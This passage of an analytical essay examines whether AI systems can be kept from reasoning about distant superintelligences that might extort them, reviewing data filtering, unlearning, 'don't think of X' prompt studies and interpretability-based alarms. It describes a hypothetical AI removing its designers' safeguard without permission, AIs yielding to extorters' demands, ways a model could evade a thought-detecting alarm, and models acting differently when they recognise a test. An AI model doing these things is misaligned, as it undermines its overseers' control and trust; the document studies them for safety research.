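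The post's alternative is to give the AI a sound "logical immune system", the ability to think about distant superintelligences without being manipulated by them. An AI with good defences would have no reason to undo its designers' work. The post admits that its author has no idea how to build such a system and that one story leaves room for many objections.

**Would the AI notice the block?** The AI might notice, because an exclusion leaves gaps. If it predicts almost everything well but fails whenever aliens come up, it has evidence that something is interfering with it. But an AI preparing strawberries may never run into the gap. The post claims that nearly any early superintelligence will end up thinking about distant ones, but supports this mainly with the story. The designers could also have kept science fiction away from the AI. The post rejects this because testing such a sheltered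 AI would reveal little about how to align later systems. That is a reasonable objection to the test, but it doesn't show that the exclusion would fail.

**Could it suspect an extorter?** The AI can suspect that a distant superintelligence installed the block only if it can think about distant superintelligences. A complete exclusion would prevent this suspicion. The story therefore requires a partial exclusion, which lets the AI think about aliens in general but stops it from connecting them with its values. This is the kind designers are most likely to achieve, so the argument is a real problem for Yudkowsky's suggestion that a partial exclusion might be enough.

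**Is the suspicion reasonable?** An AI that finds a block against modelling extorters should become more suspicious of tampering only if tamperers are more likely than honest designers to install one, and the post gives no reason to think so. An extorter that relies on its target's reasoning gains nothing from a block that prevents that reasoning. Only a superintelligence that had already got what it wanted would have much use for one. Suppose the AI starts with a 1 per cent suspicion that it has been tampered with. If honest designers would install such a block half the time and tamperers one time in twenty, finding it should reduce that suspicion to about 0.1 per cent. If both were equally likely to install it, the suspicion should stay at 1 per cent.

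If the AI removed the block, it would expose itself to manipulation and might be no surer who made it, because a superintelligence able to install a convincing block could probably also arrange what the AI finds afterwards. The AI could look for safer evidence first, such as records of its own training, although a thorough simulator could fake those too. An AI that removes safeguards without permission also has a more general fault, and designers who had corrected that fault would have less to fear from this scenario.

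The post therefore makes a good case that an exclusion can be "metastable", meaning that it lasts only until the right disturbance comes along. It doesn't show that robustness is easier, because designers who don't know how to build a lasting exclusion also, according to the post, don't know how to build a logical immune system.

### How would the AI know what the extorter wants?

The longest exchange in the post's comments concerns a different weakness. One commenter imagines an AI on Earth that suspects a distant superintelligence of running a trillion copies of it, and asks how the AI could know that this superintelligence exists or what it wants. If every possible world is real, countless other superintelligences are simulating the same AI and making contradictory demands. For this reason, the commenter guesses that acausal dealings between universes are never rational.

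The post's author suggested that an AI would infer the demand from hints, as people do when someone won't speak plainly. The author added that it should not do this, since stories from many cultures warn against bargaining with demons and almost none end well. The commenter answered that no hint could reach the AI on Earth. Its simulated copies must have exactly the same experiences as the original, so they can't receive one either. If an AI does receive a real hint, it must be in a simulation and under the direct power of whoever runs it, so the threat is no longer acausal.

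This is a strong objection to threats that require signals, but an AI might also guess a demand from general facts about which goals are common, and contradictory demands protect it only as long as it can't. Suppose 1,000 equally likely extorters each want something different and would all punish refusal equally. An AI that obeys one avoids a thousandth of the expected punishment and still has to give up its own goals. If 300 of them wanted the same thing, obeying them would avoid 30 per cent of the expected punishment, and an AI that weighed threats one at a time might give in.

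Greater capability would make a rule against modelling extorters both more useful and harder to maintain. Present systems hardly need the rule if they can't tell what any extorter wants. A much more capable AI might be able to tell, but it would also be better at building substitutes for the forbidden models and at noticing that something was blocking its thoughts.

The commenter conceded that simulated copies are a separate problem. If they outnumber the original, it is rational for the AI to take that into account, and the best its makers can do is give it evidence that they made it. The post's author noted that most people find the idea of living in a simulation at least slightly convincing, and saw no reason to expect AIs to be different.

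### A rule the AI agrees with

In the 2024 story, the AI treats the block as something imposed on it. A person who avoids reading the last page of a detective novel is also following a restriction, but doesn't try to get round it, since they want the ending to be a surprise. An AI might likewise keep a rule against modelling extorters if it understood that extorters could exploit what it worked out.

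This kind of restraint handles connected facts better than a built-in filter, which can catch only what its designers anticipated. An AI that knows why it is avoiding the subject can recognise when an innocent-looking variable is coming to represent an extorter's demand, and stop there. It also has less reason to see the restriction as evidence of tampering, because it can follow the argument for having one.

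But to agree with the rule, an AI has to know that acausal threats are possible, which requires modelling extorters at least coarsely. It could then think that some extorters might punish agents for declining to model them. Excluding all modelling of extorters would prevent that thought.

The AI will also keep the rule only while it accepts the reasons for it. An AI that stays ignorant because it expects to give in to threats will drop the rule once it believes it has become firm enough to refuse. It should do so if that belief is accurate, so Christiano's point about self-knowledge matters here.

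An AI that overestimates its chance of refusing a threat could lose by dropping the rule. In the earlier example, where expected trade was worth 1 unit, modelling other agents was better than ignorance if the AI was more than two-thirds likely to refuse. An AI that puts this chance at 90 per cent expects to gain 0.7 units by dropping the rule, but if the true chance is only 50 per cent, it loses 0.5 units on average. The AI would need some way of testing its firmness before relying on it, and ordinary blackmail is an imperfect test because the AI doesn't work out the threat for itself.

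Designers could combine the two approaches by installing an exclusion, telling the AI about it and explaining why it is there. An AI that later found the exclusion would already have an explanation for it, and might ask the designers about it before removing it. This would weaken the 2024 argument considerably, but the explanation would introduce the AI to the subject that the exclusion was supposed to keep from it.

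### When should AIs take up the subject?

Arbital's rule was for limited AIs and left open what a more trustworthy successor should do. One answer is to postpone the subject until the AI has made its own commitments. Discussion from 2025 focuses on what an AI would need to understand before anyone could leave such decisions to it.

A natural policy is to make AIs wiser before they do anything irreversible in unfamiliar areas such as acausal trade. This is difficult partly because nobody can check their answers. An AI might estimate a 21.3 per cent chance that distant superintelligences make decisions as it does, but an excellent record of forecasting events on Earth would do little to justify that figure. People and AIs can also disagree about which decision theory is right, and no experiment would settle the disagreement. So an AI that is safe and skilful wherever its developers can test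 it may still approach acausal trade in a way they would reject on reflection.

Leaving the question to later AIs doesn't entirely solve this, because the first AIs to receive it will influence how their successors think. An AI might bind itself to do whatever a wiser version of itself would have wanted, but it has to define "wiser" in its present terms, perhaps as having better reasons for its prior. If it later decides that reasoning from priors was a mistake, it is still bound by a definition that depends on them.

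An exclusion could make this worse, because an AI that avoids a subject may still make commitments that affect that subject, such as rules about when to bargain or which of its values it may change. The Center on Long-Term Risk worries similarly that developers could rule out surrogate goals without meaning to. The risk is smaller if the AI avoids irreversible commitments while the exclusion lasts, although competition with other AIs might make that difficult.

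Designers also have some reason not to investigate every detail first. What one agent learns about another can change how they bargain, so the designers' research might weaken the position of the AI they are trying to prepare. They can study how an AI should revise its commitments, or what counts as good evidence about distant agents, without working out what any particular extorter would demand.

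No AI developer appears to have published guidance for its models that mentions acausal threats. General instructions about manipulation or tampering with safeguards might affect what a model does, but they don't settle whether it should think about distant extorters.

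## How well can current AI models be kept from knowing or thinking about something?

Researchers do not appear to have published any experiment testing whether an AI model obeys an instruction not to reason about extorters. But they have tried to keep language models ignorant of dangerous biology, and have measured what happens inside a model told not to think about a bridge or a polar bear. The results give a rough idea of how effective an epistemic exclusion would be today. They are less informative about an AI that could work out the forbidden subject for itself, as the target of an acausal threat does.

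### Leaving a subject out of the training data

A language model learns most of what it knows from text, so the simplest way to keep it ignorant of a subject is to remove the relevant documents before training. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this with biology that might help someone make a weapon. They tested for "proxy" knowledge, which is harmless in itself but indicates how much a model knows about topics such as enhanced viruses and bioterrorism.

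The filter searched every document for terms on a blocklist, such as "pathogen". The strict version discarded any document with at least two of these terms, which removed 8 to 9 per cent of the collection. In a looser version, a small classifier checked the flagged documents from the final stage of training and kept the harmless ones, so the filter removed only 5 per cent of the data for that stage.

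O'Brien and colleagues then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns). The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on tests of general knowledge and common sense. On the standard four-option biology test, a model could score 46 per cent just by picking the longest answer. The team therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and also ran a version that never showed the options side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version.

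Next, the team tried to teach the models what they had missed by training them further on about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of relevant scientific text, in up to 10,000 steps. The filtered models withstood over ten times as much of this training as models whose knowledge the team had suppressed after their initial training.

Putting the information in the prompt was much more effective. The team had another model write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models answered well when the prompt included the abstract, so they could still use the facts that filtering had removed.

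This is a serious limitation for a defence against acausal extortion. A model has to read about which mutations appeared in a laboratory experiment because it can't deduce them, but an AI that knows about ordinary blackmail, game theory and the size of the universe already has most of what it needs to think of a distant extorter. If it puts these ideas together, it has in effect supplied the missing information itself. Designers could easily filter out the few existing discussions of acausal extortion, but this would also remove the arguments for refusing to give in.

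Filtering is better suited to delaying when a model learns something. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could train a model without dual-use biology and let it consult a database on the subject only when working for trusted users. Designers could similarly withhold writing about acausal threats until an AI had committed to refusing them.

### Removing knowledge after training

Designers can also try to remove knowledge from a model after training it. One method, circuit breaking, retrains the model to change the internal activity that harmful text produces, while leaving its response to harmless text intact. In the same experiments, this hid the biology about as well as filtering did. The retrained models also resisted answering when the prompt included the abstract. Circuit breaking is closer to an epistemic exclusion than filtering is, because it interferes with how the model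 uses information as well as what it remembers.

But further training on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly made circuit breaking ineffective, while the filtered models still lacked the filtered-out knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues report that a few hundred steps of further training, or fewer, can consistently undo existing attempts to make models resist tampering. They quote Jain and colleagues' (2023) explanation that fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples) usually adds a thin "wrapper" around abilities that are still there.

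A distant extorter can't retrain anyone's model, but developers routinely update their own models and could accidentally restore suppressed knowledge. Combining circuit breaking with filtering gave the best protection overall, but no tested method withstood both further biology training and an abstract in the prompt.

The team also tried teaching false biology. They had a model write false versions of the scientific documents, one set subtly wrong and the other blatantly wrong, and added these to the training data. This did not convincingly improve on filtering alone, and it often raised the filtered models' scores on the biology tests. The team suspects that even false documents made the models more familiar with biological concepts, which helped them guess. By the same reasoning, an AI trained on reassuring falsehoods about extorters might be better able to think about extorters than one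 that had read nothing about them.

### Working out what the data leaves out

Filtering also works only if the model can't reconstruct what is missing. *Connecting the Dots*, a 2024 paper by Johannes Treutlein and others, showed that models sometimes can. The team fine-tuned a language model on the distances between well-known cities and one city that appeared only as a code number. Afterwards, the model could identify the city as Paris without writing out any reasoning. Such inferences were unreliable, especially for smaller models and complicated patterns.

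The two findings are compatible because a few distances are enough to identify a city, but general knowledge of biology isn't enough to predict the result of a particular experiment. The difficulty of inferring an extorter's demand probably falls somewhere in between. The demand depends partly on which goals are common among powerful AIs, which many texts discuss, but no document on Earth establishes what an AI in another galaxy wants. The filtered biology models were also small, so their failure to fill the gap is weak evidence of what a much larger model could infer.

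### Telling a model not to think about a word

An AI that has already read about extorters can't be ignorant of them, but it might still avoid thinking about them. Anthropic ran a simple test of this kind of restraint in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, published in October 2025. It asked nine Claude models to write out a given sentence, and told them either to think about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums", while writing or not to think about it.

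A language model processes text in a series of layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers. The experimenters had already found a characteristic pattern of numbers for each word. As the model wrote, they measured how closely its numbers matched the pattern for "aquariums" and compared this with the match for unrelated words.

Every model represented the word more strongly when told to think about it than when told not to. But even when told not to, most models still represented it more strongly than the unrelated words. The effect of changing the instruction was usually larger in older, less capable models, so the experiment gives no evidence that this kind of control improves with capability.

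In Claude Opus 4.1, the most recent model tested, the word's pattern faded by the final layer and had practically no effect on what the model wrote, so someone who read only the output could not tell that the model was representing aquariums. In the oldest models, the pattern lasted through the final layer.

Promising the model a reward for thinking about aquariums worked about as well as telling it to. Remarks such as "I don't often think about aquariums" had the same or nearly the same effect as their positive versions, so the models were responding to the instruction or incentive, not just to a negative word nearby. The introspection study suggests that the forbidden word leaves a trace simply because the instruction contains it, and some parts of a model probably carry information forward from earlier text fairly indiscriminately.

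### Silent arithmetic and the Golden Gate Bridge

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, used a more informative measure. For each word in a model's vocabulary, they found the internal pattern that, on average, makes the model more likely to say that word later. By checking which of these patterns are active, they can list the words a model is ready to say, whether or not it says them. Anthropic stresses that it did not design these patterns.

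When researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting, "orange" ranked first in several layers. When they told it to work out 3² − 2 while copying the same sentence, it did the calculation without writing any of it down, with "nine" appearing in the middle layers and "seven" in later ones.

The experiment also included instructions to ignore the item. The item then appeared much less often than when the model was told to focus on it, but more often than when nobody mentioned it, in which case it almost never appeared. The arithmetic task is the closest example here to declining an inference, because the prompt contains the sum but not its answer. It is still very different from modeling an extorter, which would take many steps of reasoning about an agent the prompt never describes.

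Wording made a considerable difference. Merely mentioning a concept could activate it almost as strongly as telling the model to focus on it, and "Don't think about X" suppressed X less than telling the model to ignore it. In a separate test with 40 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, Gurnee and colleagues told the model not to think of the concept while it copied a sentence. The model copied every sentence perfectly, but in nearly every trial the concept was among the top five words at some point.

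Words beginning with "fail" also appeared in 93 per cent of these trials, and "damn" in 82 per cent. Neither appeared when the instruction was to think about the concept. Before Anthropic trained the same model to act as an assistant, the figures were 17 and 30 per cent. Gurnee and colleagues tentatively interpret this as the model keeping track of its own thinking, but the instruction might have triggered these words whether or not the model had failed.

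The experiments show that a prohibition usually fails to keep a named idea out of a model's processing, but they don't show that the model will then reason about the idea. Activating a concept isn't enough to count as modelling an extorter, because a model in which the word "extorter" is active may not have inferred any demand. If it were enough, the chance of modelling would be close to 1 and the defence would almost always fail.

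### Does the prohibition make things worse?

People who try not to think of a white bear tend to think of it more often afterwards. In *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026) looked for a similar effect in three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They gave the models writing tasks, such as describing an arctic environment, and varied what the prompt said about a concept such as a white bear. They then trained simple classifiers, called probes, to detect the concept from the model's internal activity.

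The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B, the model studied most closely. Probe scores run from 0 to 1. Each is an average over all the words, taken at the layer where forbidding the concept raised the score most.

| What the prompt says about the concept | Probe score | Responses that name it |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.16 | 10% |
| Include it | 0.76 | 48% |
| Do not mention it | 0.79 | 0% |
| Do not mention or allude to something that fits its description | 0.66 | 0% |

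The model never broke the prohibition in its written output, but the concept was about as easy to detect inside the model as when the prompt had asked for it. Asking for the concept usually gave the higher detection score across layers and methods, so Ramnauth and Scassellati do not claim a full white-bear effect. The scores are high partly because the prompt names the concept, although describing the concept without naming it also raised them.

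The forbidden concept also slightly affected what the models wrote. When told not to mention self-harm, models often wrote about crisis management and psychiatric care. The responses were slightly closer in meaning to the forbidden concept than responses to prompts that never mentioned it.

Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025) report a rebound in *Don't Think of the White Bear*. They told nine open models not to mention a word, added up to 1,024 tokens of distracting text, and measured how likely each model was to produce the word next. The word was more likely soon after the instruction than after the longest distractions, especially when the distracting text was on a related topic. One of the largest models, GPT-OSS-20B, showed little or no rebound.

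This comparison can't separate the effect of the prohibition from the effect of having just read the word. A fairer control would mention the word recently without forbidding it. Mann and colleagues also switched off individual attention heads, the parts of a model that determine which earlier text it uses, and found that 15 to 20 out of more than 1,000 typically accounted for at least 80 per cent of the effect. If that result holds up, developers might be able to make prohibitions more effective by adjusting a few heads.

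Another approach is to tell the model what to do instead. *Measuring and Mitigating Post-hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) argues that a model told not to reveal an answer has to keep track of that answer to check that it is complying, and that this biases everything it writes. The paper proposes giving the model a plan for the structure of its response. This resembles asking people to think of a red Volkswagen whenever the bear comes to mind. For a limited AI, it would mean specifying which people and machines to reason about, without listing distant agents to avoid. The self-checking explanation is an interpretation by analogy with human psychology, though, and evidence from the model's internal activity might contradict it.

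### Could an alarm catch the thought?

Arbital suggested raising an alarm when an AI starts to imagine distant superintelligences manipulating it. Gurnee and colleagues' technique is a plausible starting point for such an alarm. In safety tests, it picked up words such as "leverage" and "manipulation" even when the model's output didn't contain them.

The basic version of the readout can show only concepts that are single tokens in the model's vocabulary, and "blackmail" is not one of them. When a model was considering blackmail, the readout showed only the fragment "black". A modified version recovered the whole word, but the researchers had to choose its vocabulary in advance.

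A model can also use information without activating the word for it. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage whose next word had to be an adjective. It continued the passage correctly, but "adjective" appeared in the readout only when they asked it what part of speech came next. Similarly, an AI might take an extorter's demand into account when predicting a rival's behaviour without activating any word that would set off the alarm.

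Even an imperfect alarm would help if it stopped the AI before the AI complied. Suppose an AI has a 0.5 chance of modelling an extorter and will certainly comply if it does, but an alarm catches nine out of ten of these cases. The chance of compliance falls to 0.05, below the threshold of 0.18 in the earlier example. If the prize were a hundred times larger, the threshold would be lower, and the alarm could miss no more than about 1 case in 250. Nobody has measured how often a real alarm would miss a thought of this kind.

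Designers might go further and erase the relevant patterns whenever they appear. Gurnee and colleagues did this with words about ethics in a version of Claude Haiku 4.5 that they had trained to be more honest. The training had cut the model's dishonesty score on one test from 0.25 to 0.07, and erasing 176 word patterns raised it to 0.22. So removing a set of concepts can largely remove their influence on behaviour. But on a second test, training had cut the score from 0.38 to 0.05, and erasing the patterns raised it only to 0.23. Much of what the model had learned there seems to have worked through other patterns. Stand-in variables pose the same problem for an epistemic exclusion.

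### Predicting agents the model never meets

An AI is exposed to acausal extortion only if it can predict agents it has no contact with. Chan (2025) addresses this ability in the research note *Evaluating Prediction in Acausal Mixed-Motive Settings*. In mixed-motive settings, agents' interests partly agree and partly conflict, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Chan considers acausal interactions of this kind potentially very important.

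A LessWrong comment on related work distinguishes being willing to cooperate with agents that reason similarly from being able to. Different models would need further, possibly quite advanced, abilities to collude at a distance. A target of extortion would probably need even more, since it also has to infer a demand and check a commitment.

The contradictory Claude Haiku 4.5 responses described earlier show that a current model can be far from having a settled policy. This might make it a poor trading partner, but inconsistency doesn't protect it from threats. A model that understood every threat and gave in to one in five would still be above the earlier threshold of 0.18.

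Researchers could test more directly whether a model can refrain from thinking about an extorter. They could scatter clues about a fictional distant agent through a set of documents, then set a task that the model can do slightly better if it works out what that agent would demand. They would forbid this reasoning in one group of prompts, mention the agent without forbidding anything in another, and leave the agent out of a third. They could estimate how often the model reasons about the extorter by looking for the demand in its internal activity as well as its output. In separate trials, they could state the demand openly and count how often the model complies.

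The model might behave differently if it recognised the story as a test. Gurnee and colleagues found that words such as "fake" and "fictional" sometimes became active during safety evaluations, and that erasing them could make the model behave badly when it otherwise had not. A model might therefore ignore an obviously fictional extorter but not one it has thought of itself.
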